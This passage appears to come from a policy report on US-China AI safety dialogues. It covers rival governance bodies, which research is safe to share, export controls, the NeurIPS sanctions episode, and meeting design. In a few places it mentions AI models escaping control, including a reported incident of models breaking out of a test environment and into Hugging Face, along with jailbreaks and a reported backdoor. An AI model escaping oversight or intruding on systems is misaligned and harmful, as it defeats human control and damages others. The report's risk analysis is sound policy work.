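One argument for admitting China is that it will otherwise set up rival institutions. Some evidence supports this. In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies condemned "exclusive 'small circles'" in AI, according to Xinhua. The timing also fits, since Li Qiang proposed WAICO eight months after the Network first met without China.

But China's ambitions in global AI governance are older than the Network. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit and more than a year before the Network's first meeting. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative when it was founded. Guterres had reason to be polite as a guest at the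 conference, but the dates support his description.

WAICO also has a different purpose from the Network. AI Central cites a study that compared WAICO with 15 existing AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the center of its work. Joining the Network, which discusses benchmarks, would not have given China a way to lead developing countries on AI or an international headquarters in Shanghai, so China would probably have founded WAICO even if it had been in the Network from the start.

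Exclusion may matter more for evaluation. Tanner and colleagues report that CAICT launched an initiative at a UN summit on AI in Geneva in July 2026, asking organizations around the world to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources. This is much closer to what the Network does, and CAICT might have had less reason to start it if it had already been working with the Network's members. Two sets of testing standards would make results harder to compare, and a developer might pass one and fail the other.

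There still seems to be some demand in China for a common approach. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that several people he met in Shanghai volunteered their support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. He thinks Western governments should take part in WAICO's technical work on evaluation, perhaps as observers, instead of boycotting it.

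Singer and colleagues found that the British and American institutes inspired a group of Chinese experts to push for a counterpart, which became CnAISDA. If foreign institutes never work with CnAISDA, those experts may find it harder to persuade officials in Beijing that China should help write shared tests instead of promoting its own.

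## Which safety research can be shared without strengthening a rival?

If Chinese and foreign evaluators wrote a safety test together, each might also learn how to build a better model. This would be capability spillover, in which safety work, or talk about it, also helps someone make AI more powerful. Training models on people's ratings of their answers is a familiar example. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, mention a less obvious one, interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a model. Safety researchers' work on it seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

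Avoiding every subject that could help a rival at all would leave little to discuss, so organizers need to know which subjects carry a small enough risk to accept.

### Four ways cooperation could backfire

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks. Joint research could make the world's best models more capable. A country might object because it wants the improvement for itself, or because it thinks nobody should have it yet. Cooperation could also help a rival that is behind catch up. The rival might learn from the research itself, or from knowledge and equipment that the leading country contributed to the project.

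The other two risks have less to do with who has the best model. Some projects would expose secrets about other sensitive technology. For instance, to estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a country's computer networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak. A malicious partner could also use a project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use. Such suspicions already exist in both China and the United States. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

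Guest and Williams also worry that people at a dialogue may reveal how good their models are, which these four risks don't quite cover. If a developer says that it has started testing for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that its models are close to having that ability. A rival could use that knowledge to plan around a strength or target a weakness. It is less clear whether the knowledge would also make the rival race harder. Guest and Williams point out that formal models of technology races give conflicting results on this, and that a rival with no information might imagine something worse than the truth.

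### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues rate each risk in four areas where people have proposed or begun cooperation. This table gives their ratings in simpler words.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a malicious partner an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Very low | Very low | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
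| Protocols and best practices | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Infrastructure | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate |

A verification mechanism is a technical procedure for checking claims about an AI system or its hardware. One example would be a device that confirms how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The device does nothing to improve the model, and the rival learns only whether the figure the developer declared is correct. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign planes observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The device carries some risk in the other two columns. Its designers might need details of the chips it monitors, and an inspector checking it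 at a data center would see how the owner guards the building. A partner could also build in a hidden flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Designing the device in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common form for reporting AI incidents. Its drafters would mostly write down what both sides already know, so the work would hardly improve anyone's models. They could leave out anything that touches on national security, and they wouldn't need access to each other's systems. The very low rating in the last column fits the risk of sabotage better than the political risk, because a country can still push for a standard that suits its own companies, as Chinese firms have done in telecommunications.

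Infrastructure means the tools and machines that safety researchers use, so a single rating for it covers items with very different risks. The riskiest example is a large computing cluster that both countries share, because a partner could use it to develop a more powerful or harmful model instead of studying safety. Sharing makes this easier to notice, since each partner can see some of what the other is running. But building the cluster on existing national facilities could reveal how those facilities work, and a partner could tamper with the cluster. Testing software such as Britain's Inspect is much safer to share, and anyone can already download it.

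Sharing evaluations reveals more. Suppose the two countries designed a test of whether a model can break into a company's network. Measuring that ability doesn't increase it, though developers may try to build models that pass a hard test. The larger risk comes from sharing elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to perform at its best. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since put that instruction into their products. A good hacking test also contains expert knowledge about attacks. If the partners test an unreleased model together, one has to give the other access to it.

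Verification and protocols get the best ratings because both can be limited to what the parties already know or have agreed to reveal. Evaluations and infrastructure rate worse because an evaluation is meant to discover something new about a model, and infrastructure has many uses besides safety. Bucknall and colleagues rate no area worse than moderate, however, and do not conclude that rivals should avoid evaluations and infrastructure. They think that research on the basic theory of evaluation would be less likely to leak secrets about current AI systems.

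However, verification is still far from ready for use. Mathematical methods for proving that software behaves as intended don't yet work on large language models, and devices for monitoring AI chips are at an early stage. Scientists from both countries therefore have plenty to work on, but it may be years before their work makes a model safer.

### Techniques that make models safer

The four areas leave out methods of making a model itself behave better, which is what many people think of as safety research. Guest and Williams suggest three kinds that have little spillover. Multi-agent safety aims to prevent accidents when AI systems interact, as trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash" on financial markets. It suits a dialogue because the interacting systems may belong to companies in different countries. Power aversion means designing AI not to gather money or influence it doesn't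 need, which if anything makes it less capable. Anomaly detection means noticing when a system behaves strangely or receives an unusual request.

Guest and Williams also divide dangerous abilities into two groups. Offensive abilities, such as knowing how to make a bioweapon, would help a country attack its enemies. Evasive abilities help a model escape human control, for example by copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. They would share technical details about testing for evasive abilities but not for offensive ones, because it's hard to see how a country could use a model that escapes its own operators as a weapon against someone else.

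This distinction was sensible in 2024, but events have weakened it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from a test environment, so one incident involved both kinds of ability. Testing whether a model can break out of a secure environment now partly tests whether it can break into one. Guest and Williams themselves warned that methods for testing whether AI can act on its own might help people build better AI agents, which many companies now sell. Some evasive abilities are still easier to discuss, such as a model's ability to notice that someone is testing it.

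### Where the two countries already agree

Organizers could instead start from what both countries say they care about. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company reports and papers announcing new models. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages (241 Chinese and 189 American) by the risk or governance approach each discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how much the countries agreed on each topic and discussed the cases where their judgments differed.

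The researchers found strong agreement on four topics: giving users information about the AI systems they deal with, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and bringing officials, companies and experts together. Agreement was moderate on a longer list of topics, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias, model evaluations, adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), outside audits and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. Agreement was weak on privacy and on who should be liable for harm.

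Moderate agreement between Chinese and American documents can hide a large difference. Both countries' documents mentioned chemical hazards, for example, but CAICT listed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused on how much AI adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A 2024 draft of a Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not. China's more recent safety frameworks cover such weapons explicitly, so the two countries are probably closer on this than they were.

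The American half of the comparison is more outdated. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and many of those came from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also did not calculate how consistently different readers would sort the same passages.

Agreement on a topic doesn't make it safe to share. Both countries believe in adversarial testing, but if they exchanged successful attacks, each would learn how to get past the safeguards on the other's models. It makes more sense to look for topics that both countries agree on and can safely share. Watermarking is one, since both countries want it and Bucknall and colleagues class it as a form of verification. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that C2PA, an industry group that develops labels showing where a picture or video came from, should admit Chinese companies or hold separate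 talks with them.

The security of model weights is a harder case. Both countries want to prevent theft, and Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could write common standards for protecting weights, as they have for encryption. But each company would have to keep its actual defenses secret, especially from people it suspects of wanting to steal its models.

Xiao, of Tsinghua University, would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, including efforts to make the two countries' watermarks compatible. Xiao also sees room for agreement on evaluation methods, testing before release, incident reporting and ways of classifying risks. Incident reporting and risk classification would count as protocols, so they should be fairly safe to share. An exchange on evaluation methods needs more care. Chinese experts often ask for one, and American skeptics will suspect that they want it for the elicitation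 techniques.

### Sharing the method but not the contents

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* proposes that the two countries discuss how to run safety tests but keep the contents of those tests to themselves. They could talk about how to set up a red team, when to use AI models instead of human experts as attackers, and how to test a model that is part of a larger product, such as a coding assistant. They would withhold the specific tricks that make a model misbehave, their elicitation methods, and any biological or chemical knowledge that could make a model dangerous.

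The essay also suggests that the countries could discuss safeguards that work outside the model, such as filters and limits on use, but not those that require access to its inner workings. This would protect trade secrets, but censors could still adapt the filters.

Some governments already follow a similar rule. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED, 2026) distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, what they should tell trusted bodies such as other governments, and what they should tell only the developer. An evaluator who can't release a set of dangerous questions could still explain how experts wrote and checked them, and perhaps make up some harmless examples. Evaluators also have a reason to withhold questions that aren't dangerous, because developers may train new models on anything that appears online, which ruins the test.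 Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should withhold some kinds of information even from the rest of the Network and decide on others case by case.

For now, most Western evaluators would share with Chinese colleagues only what they would share with the general public. Meeting to discuss published work can still be useful, because papers leave out many small decisions, and people who made those decisions badly can help others avoid the same mistakes. The benefit is modest, though, and depends on participants being willing to discuss what went wrong.

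### A worked example: does AI help novices do dangerous biology?

Suppose a Chinese institute and an American one want to know whether a current AI model helps untrained people do dangerous biology. They can't ethically test this with a real pathogen, but they could adapt a trial that used harmless substitutes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks, such as measuring liquids accurately and keeping cells alive, that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

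Only nine people completed the main sequence of tasks, four with AI and five without. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were generally small enough to be due to chance. The models are now more than a year old, so the result may not hold for current ones, but the design of the trial is still useful.

A new trial of how much AI helps novices would do little to advance the global frontier, because counting how many novices succeed doesn't improve a model. But it could help a rival catch up if the institutes shared their elicitation techniques, which are methods for getting the most out of a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The models often did better alone than the novices did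 with their help, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Techniques for doing so would interest any developer.

The trial could also expose secrets. If the American institute chose its tasks from a government list of the attacks it fears most, its Chinese partner could work out what was on the list. The institutes can avoid this by choosing tasks from published research.

The last risk, a malicious partner, comes mostly from giving that partner access to models. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. American companies would be very reluctant to give a Chinese institute that kind of access to their best models. Each institute could instead test models from its own country, or both could test the same open-weight model, which they can already download.

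A dishonest partner might also fake its results to make its country's models look harmless. Some precautions in the original trial would make this harder. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, and the staff who graded the work didn't know either. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, so others could check for tampering. The US government runs that source, so a Chinese partner might want a different one.

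| Part of the exercise | Share it with the other country? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Study design, such as who takes part and what the comparison group may use | Yes | Published trials already describe it |
| Harmless stand-in tasks | Yes, once biosecurity experts have checked them | They show how well novices work without involving a pathogen |
| Statistics, including sample size and the plan for analysis | Yes | The methods are the same as in medical trials |
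| Overall results | Usually | An alarming result might draw attention to a dangerous model |
| Elicitation techniques | Only in outline | The details could make a rival's models better |
| The specific attacks that the tasks represent | No | They could guide an attacker |
| Dangerous questions and answers, and jailbreaks that worked | No | They could cause harm directly |

The table is close to the advice in Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects discussions among leading AI companies. The companies are stricter in one respect, because they would publish only an outline of the methods of a study like this one and keep the details among trusted experts. Yet Hong and colleagues published their methods at length, with the approval of an advisory board that included a representative of the Forum. This suggests that experts will accept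 more openness when they can check that a particular study's tasks are harmless.

Elicitation is the hardest part to decide on. If the institutes don't discuss it at all, they can't tell whether a difference in their results comes from the models or from the testers' skill. A team that was bad at elicitation might also conclude that a dangerous model was safe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts think evaluators should publish their techniques, but not enough agreed for the Forum to recommend it. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that evaluators could reveal how many hours they spent improving a model's performance, or general principles such as letting the model use tools. The two institutes could do the same, though they would still have some trouble comparing their results.

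The statistics are harmless to share and would be valuable. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the main tasks. The real figures were below 7% in both groups, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A Chinese institute that knew this could avoid running an eight-week trial that was too small. If both institutes ran the same tasks in their own laboratories and combined the numbers, they would get a clearer answer than either could alone, without sending anyone into the other's laboratory.

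The two institutes should agree before they start on what to do if the result is alarming. The Forum reports that some experts want evaluators to share more when a test suggests that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. If the model has the ability, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish only general findings, such as the overall level of risk. The evaluators can tell the developer of a closed model and wait for a fix, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. In that case, the two institutes might have to warn their governments and keep the details quiet for much longer.

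### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings from Bucknall and colleagues are the informed opinions of 22 authors, including people from universities and think tanks in several countries. They did not measure how much anyone had gained from past cooperation or report how far they disagreed among themselves. Two of them worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the IDAIS meetings, and another, Yoshua Bengio, helped start those meetings, so these authors had some reason to hope that cooperation would turn out to be safe. The ratings may still be right, and the reasons behind them are clear enough for a skeptic to argue with. A panel with more intelligence officials and export control lawyers might have given less favorable ratings.

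The areas are also broad. A test of whether a model refuses ordinary harmful requests in Mandarin and a test of whether it can attack a power station are both evaluations, but they pose different risks. Anyone planning a project would do better to rate its parts separately, as in the biology example.

Some ratings may have changed since the paper appeared in April 2025. General advice on elicitation is probably less sensitive now, because the best-practice guidance that the Network finished in July 2026 covers it, and AISI has made that guidance public. Tests of hacking have probably become more sensitive. Developers can improve a model by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding its successes, so a realistic practice network that scores each attack automatically could be used to train a model to hack. As models get better at such attacks, a rival gains more from having the practice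 network.

The gap between Chinese and American models has also narrowed, so Chinese developers have less to learn from a typical American researcher. But a small improvement might now be enough for them to catch up. An American who cares mainly about keeping the lead could reasonably be stricter about sharing elicitation research than Bucknall and colleagues were.

The study's biggest omission, a deliberate one, is the benefits of cooperation. It rates topics only on risk, so a topic can get an excellent rating because nobody would learn anything from discussing it. Protocols do well partly because they consist of things both sides already know. Discussing them may still be worth the effort if it leads a careless company to adopt a precaution that careful companies take for granted.

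Removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data isn't one of the four rated areas, but it may be among the most useful subjects to discuss with Chinese companies. This is because a developer has to do it before releasing the weights, and Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking data had limited success. The spillover seems small, since the aim is to make a model worse at something. But an attacker could learn what to read from a detailed list of what to remove. Experts could keep that list private and discuss how to check whether the filtering worked and how much it harmed the model's other abilities.

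## How do sanctions, export controls and travel rules limit who can take part?

Even when everyone agrees that research is safe to share, organizers still have to check that the law allows it and that guests can travel. American sanctions and export controls forbid less than many people assume. But few organizers are lawyers, and in March 2026 an incorrect web link led to a boycott of one of the world's largest AI conferences.

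### The NeurIPS boycott

A foundation in San Diego runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), so its organizers must follow American law wherever they hold it. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to The Wire China.

On March 23, 2026, the NeurIPS foundation published a handbook for that year's authors. It said the foundation could not accept papers from "Specially Designated Nationals" (SDNs), the people and organizations on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, or from anyone affiliated with them. The handbook named the correct list, but its link opened a Treasury search tool that also covers other, milder lists, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains. Reporters and researchers concluded that NeurIPS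 had shut out Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with anyone who wrote papers with them.

Chinese scientific societies reacted within days. On March 25 the China Computer Federation (CCF) asked Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. The CCF also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. The threat had some force because Chinese universities use the CCF's ratings in promotion decisions. On March 26 the Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott.

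The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, went further on March 27. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and stopped recognizing the conference's papers as representative achievements when scientists apply for CAST projects. It would still recognize a paper's academic influence if a Chinese scientific society evaluated it. Some researchers outside China also objected, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who refused to review papers for the conference.

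That same day, NeurIPS corrected the link and apologized, ending an apparent ban that had lasted four days. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and wrote that it had never intended to restrict participation beyond what the law required (NeurIPS, 2026).

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had helped oversee reviewing in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit, because a NeurIPS paper might now look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. CAST and other national bodies also asked the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive.

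The conference opens in Sydney on December 6, so nobody can yet say how many Chinese researchers stayed away. The break was not complete. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to speak on December 8. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), Liu is the first scholar employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. The organizing committee also includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. But one speaker and a few committee members are weak evidence about the thousands of authors who had to decide in May whether to submit.

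The CCF's ratings may influence authors less than outsiders suppose. The CCF had downgraded IJCAI, an older AI conference, from its A list to its B list, which should have made it less attractive to Chinese authors. They still sent more than 4,000 papers to the August 2026 meeting in Germany, over 60% of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. A boycott is a stronger signal than a downgrade, though, because a scientist who ignores it risks looking disloyal.

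### Two kinds of list

The confusion arose because the US government keeps several lists of foreign organizations, and the restrictions can differ greatly between them. Americans may not provide services to an SDN, and NeurIPS counts peer review, editing and publishing as services. Huawei and SMIC are on a different Treasury list, of companies that the Treasury links to China's military and surveillance industries. OFAC is the Treasury office that runs both lists. The second list bars Americans from buying or selling the companies' publicly traded securities (OFAC, 2021), but not from reading their papers. Eight more technology companies, including Megvii and CloudWalk, were added to it in December 2021, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

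The Commerce Department keeps a third list, the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

| List | What it restricts | What it means for a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (Treasury) | Almost all dealings with Americans, including services | An American organizer needs a license or a legal exemption before hosting a listed party |
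| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies (Treasury) | Trading in the companies' securities | Nothing, unless the organizer wants to invest in a guest's employer |
| Entity List (Commerce) | Exports of American goods, software and technology | Staff can attend, but other participants may need a license to give them anything that the export rules cover |

The lists also treat subsidiaries differently. Treasury normally sanctions any company at least half owned by SDNs, even if the company itself is not listed. OFAC's *Do the prohibitions in Executive Order (E.O.) 13959, as amended, apply* states that this rule does not apply to the military-industrial list, so a subsidiary is affected only if Treasury has listed it by name. An organizer therefore has to check who owns a guest's organization for SDN sanctions, but not for the military-industrial list.

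These distinctions are easy to get wrong. A digest that Caixin labels as AI-generated, published with its article *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), wrongly described Huawei and SMIC as being on the SDN list. Even NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, places the sanctions office in the State Department, when it is part of the Treasury.

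The narrower rule still excludes some Chinese institutions. About 873 Chinese entities are on the SDN list (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Few are likely to do AI research, but NeurIPS also turns away anyone it "reasonably believes" is affiliated with a listed entity, and it must decide for itself what counts as an affiliation.

Conference organizers can also ask the government for an exemption. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under American trade embargoes. The reversal allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to keep reviewing and copyediting work from Iran and Cuba. That case concerned whole countries rather than named organizations, so it does not settle what NeurIPS may do for an SDN, but it shows that the Treasury will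 sometimes make an exception for scientific publishing. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should say whether it had asked for an exemption.

### When a conversation is an export

US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California explains a controlled chipmaking process to a visiting scientist from Beijing, American law treats the explanation as an export to China, even though nothing has left the country. This is called a deemed export. The BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the rules, defines it as any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and counts it as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Talking to someone or showing them a document can count as a release.

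The deemed export rule depends on the listener's legal status rather than ethnicity or birthplace. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, it doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents, or people with protected status such as refugees. A Chinese-born professor with a green card can therefore receive controlled information that a visiting Chinese student may not. If the professor then takes that information to Beijing, that is an ordinary export.

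An American who explains an export-controlled process to someone from China is exporting it under US law, even if they meet in a third country such as Singapore.

Most scientific discussion falls outside these rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) exempts anything that results from fundamental research and "is intended to be published". Fundamental research means basic or applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Information that is already public is also exempt. A Tsinghua professor and a Berkeley professor can therefore discuss published tests for deception in AI models, or a draft one of them plans to publish, without a license.

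The exemption covers the results of research but not controlled technology supplied to carry it out, and this limit matters for AI safety. Stony Brook University's staff guide, *Deemed Exports*, warns about cases where a partner provides export-controlled proprietary technology, or where training or foreign staff's use of equipment reveals controlled methods.

The research exemption also depends on the intention to publish, and AI companies keep some of their most useful safety knowledge secret. The exemption would not cover an engineer from an American developer who described an elicitation technique the company never meant to publish. The engineer might still not need a license, depending on whether the export rules control that kind of technology and on who was listening. But a company lawyer would have to work that out first, and it would be quicker to advise the engineer not to discuss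 the technique.

For the biology trial described in the previous section, export controls and biosecurity experts would mostly restrict the same information. The study design and statistics were always going to be published, so the two institutes could discuss them freely. Unpublished instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen could be controlled technology, and biosecurity experts would also want to withhold them. BIS has written guidance specifically on biological and chemical research.

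Organizers like closed meetings because people speak more openly in them, but a secrecy agreement that bars participants from ever repeating what was said undermines the claim that the material was meant for publication. A rule that lets participants use what they hear, as long as they do not reveal who said it, is safer in this respect.

### Visas and exit bans

Visa restrictions can prevent Chinese researchers from travelling to a dialogue even when it is legal to invite them. The United States has for years limited visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that take part in military-civil fusion, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site. It has also investigated a growing number of Chinese scientists at American universities over alleged ties to organizations in China, The Standard reported in March 2026.

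China also restricts who can leave the country, which can keep people from attending meetings abroad even when they face no foreign sanctions. InfoCom reports that new Chinese rules allow the authorities to impose exit bans lasting months or even years on citizens who have broken export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security. In March the authorities reportedly barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving while they reviewed its sale to Meta.

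The exit rules could matter more to safety researchers if China adopts the export controls on advanced models that it proposed in October. A Moonshot engineer invited to explain how the company filtered a model's training data would have to consider whether the explanation counted as an unlicensed export, and what would happen at the airport if an official thought it did. American engineers also have to worry about unlicensed exports, but not about exit rules.

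China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants to attract them from abroad, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). For now, it may be easier to bring foreign scientists to China than to bring Chinese scientists to the United States.

Visa problems also affect meetings held outside the United States and China. Chinese researchers had the most registrations at IJCAI in Germany, 669 people or 26% of the total, but a reporter from 雷峰网 saw far fewer in the halls. Bo An, a senior member of the program committee, attributed much of the gap to strict visa officers at the consulate in Guangzhou, who had turned down many applicants. The conference published no attendance figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. NeurIPS has spread its 2026 meeting over Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. Authors could say which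 site they preferred, but NeurIPS (2026) could not guarantee their first choice, and a Chinese author sent to Atlanta would need an American visa.

An American rule that discourages visitors from China now keeps out a larger share of the world's leading AI researchers than the same rule would have in 2022. A Carnegie China study of 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to InfoCom. In 2022 the figures were 27% and 46%. The study's lead author, Damien Ma, attributes the change partly to better jobs and pay in China and partly to the difficulty of getting into the United States.

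### Joint research and access to models

The US government has restricted joint research with Chinese entities, especially in advanced AI, according to The Wire China. The restrictions stop short of a general ban, since American and Chinese scientists still publish together, though less than before. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Bucknall and colleagues found that China is the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, but a partner can stay in first place while the total number of joint papers falls.

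Researchers who want to run an experiment together also need a model they can all use. American developers deny access to users in China, and China's draft export controls could make its largest models harder to share. Using an open-weight model that is already public avoids most of these problems.

### What an organizer can do

An American organizer can usually invite Chinese scientists to discuss published safety research without breaking the law. The organizer should check each guest, the guest's employer and the employer's owners against the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). If the Treasury's search tool returns a match, the organizer should check which list it came from. Working for Huawei or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence does not make a guest an SDN, but both employers are on the Entity List, so American participants should give guests from either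 one only material that is public or meant for publication.

Speakers can confirm in advance that their material meets that test. If someone wants to present a company's unpublished methods, demonstrate restricted equipment or hand over software, a lawyer should review that session separately, early enough to leave time to apply for a license. Scientists with government grants should read the terms, since a funder can set stricter conditions than the export rules. A plainly worded policy with a link to the right list also helps.

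Fear of scrutiny can also keep researchers from taking part, even when the rules allow it. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university is very careful around Chinese counterparts for fear of unwanted scrutiny, even though all of the professor's work is public. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side", the professor said. Many scientists remember the China Initiative, a program from the first Trump administration that was meant to catch economic spies but ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage.

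A talk on published work does not need a license, and clear legal advice can help an American who is unsure about this. It helps much less when someone knows the talk is legal but still fears an investigation. Chinese scientists who worried about submitting to NeurIPS after the apology had a similar problem. The American rule no longer prevented them from submitting, but they could not be sure how their own institutions would treat them for taking part.

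## How should a technical dialogue with Chinese researchers be set up?

An organizer who knows that a meeting is legal still has to choose the guests, venue, secrecy rules and intended result. These choices affect how honestly people talk and whether anyone outside the room benefits. The fullest advice on making them is in a 2023 study by Guest and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

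### Where the advice comes from

Hardly anyone had written about how to run AI safety dialogues, so Guest and colleagues looked for past meetings where people from rival countries tried to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. They chose the Pugwash Conferences, a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California where scientists wrote safety guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that has brought together Eastern and Western researchers since 2019. They also read handbooks by people who had run Track 2 talks, and drew on their own knowledge of AI governance.

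None of this evidence fits the case closely. The handbooks are mainly about ending violent conflicts. Only five of the 139 participants at Asilomar came from Soviet institutions. The three researchers acknowledge that they had little experience of safety dialogues. Nobody has compared dialogues that follow their advice with dialogues that don't, so an organizer can depart from a recommendation when the reason for it doesn't apply.

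| Choice | Advice | Why it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | A neutral, comfortable place that is easy to reach, such as Singapore or Switzerland | Neither side is on the other's territory, and shared meals build trust | Most guests travel a long way |
| Third countries | Usually invite them | The meeting looks less like a contest between two powers | A more varied group finds it harder to agree |
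| Quotation | Let guests repeat what they heard, but not who said it | People speak more freely | Nobody has to answer in public for what they said |
| Guests' names | Consider publishing only some | Guests who would face criticism at home can still come | A statement by unnamed people is less credible |
| Language | Hire translators who know machine learning, and write a glossary | Guests notice when they are using one word for two things | Translation slows the conversation |
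| Working groups | Use them when the full meeting is stuck | A few specialists can talk more easily than a roomful of people | The other guests may not accept the result |
| Public summary | Consider one | Each country learns that experts in the other are worried too | Guests may spend their time arguing over the wording |

The advice on third countries can be hard to follow because, apart from the United States and China, Guest and colleagues count India as the only one of the ten largest producers of AI research that is not a clear American ally. An organizer who invites only the best-known experts will therefore leave the Chinese guests outnumbered by Americans and their allies. Inviting people from Brazil or Indonesia would correct this, though some may know less about frontier models.

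Funding can also make a meeting look biased. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered sympathetic to communism. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua received money from two foundations and met in neutral countries, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

A good chair can also help. The study retells a story from Peter Jones, an experienced organizer of Track 2 talks, about two deadlocked groups. Each thought its own country's politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each was waiting for the other to act first. The talks progressed again once Jones pointed this out. American and Chinese researchers could easily make the same mistake about each other's governments.

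### Whom to invite

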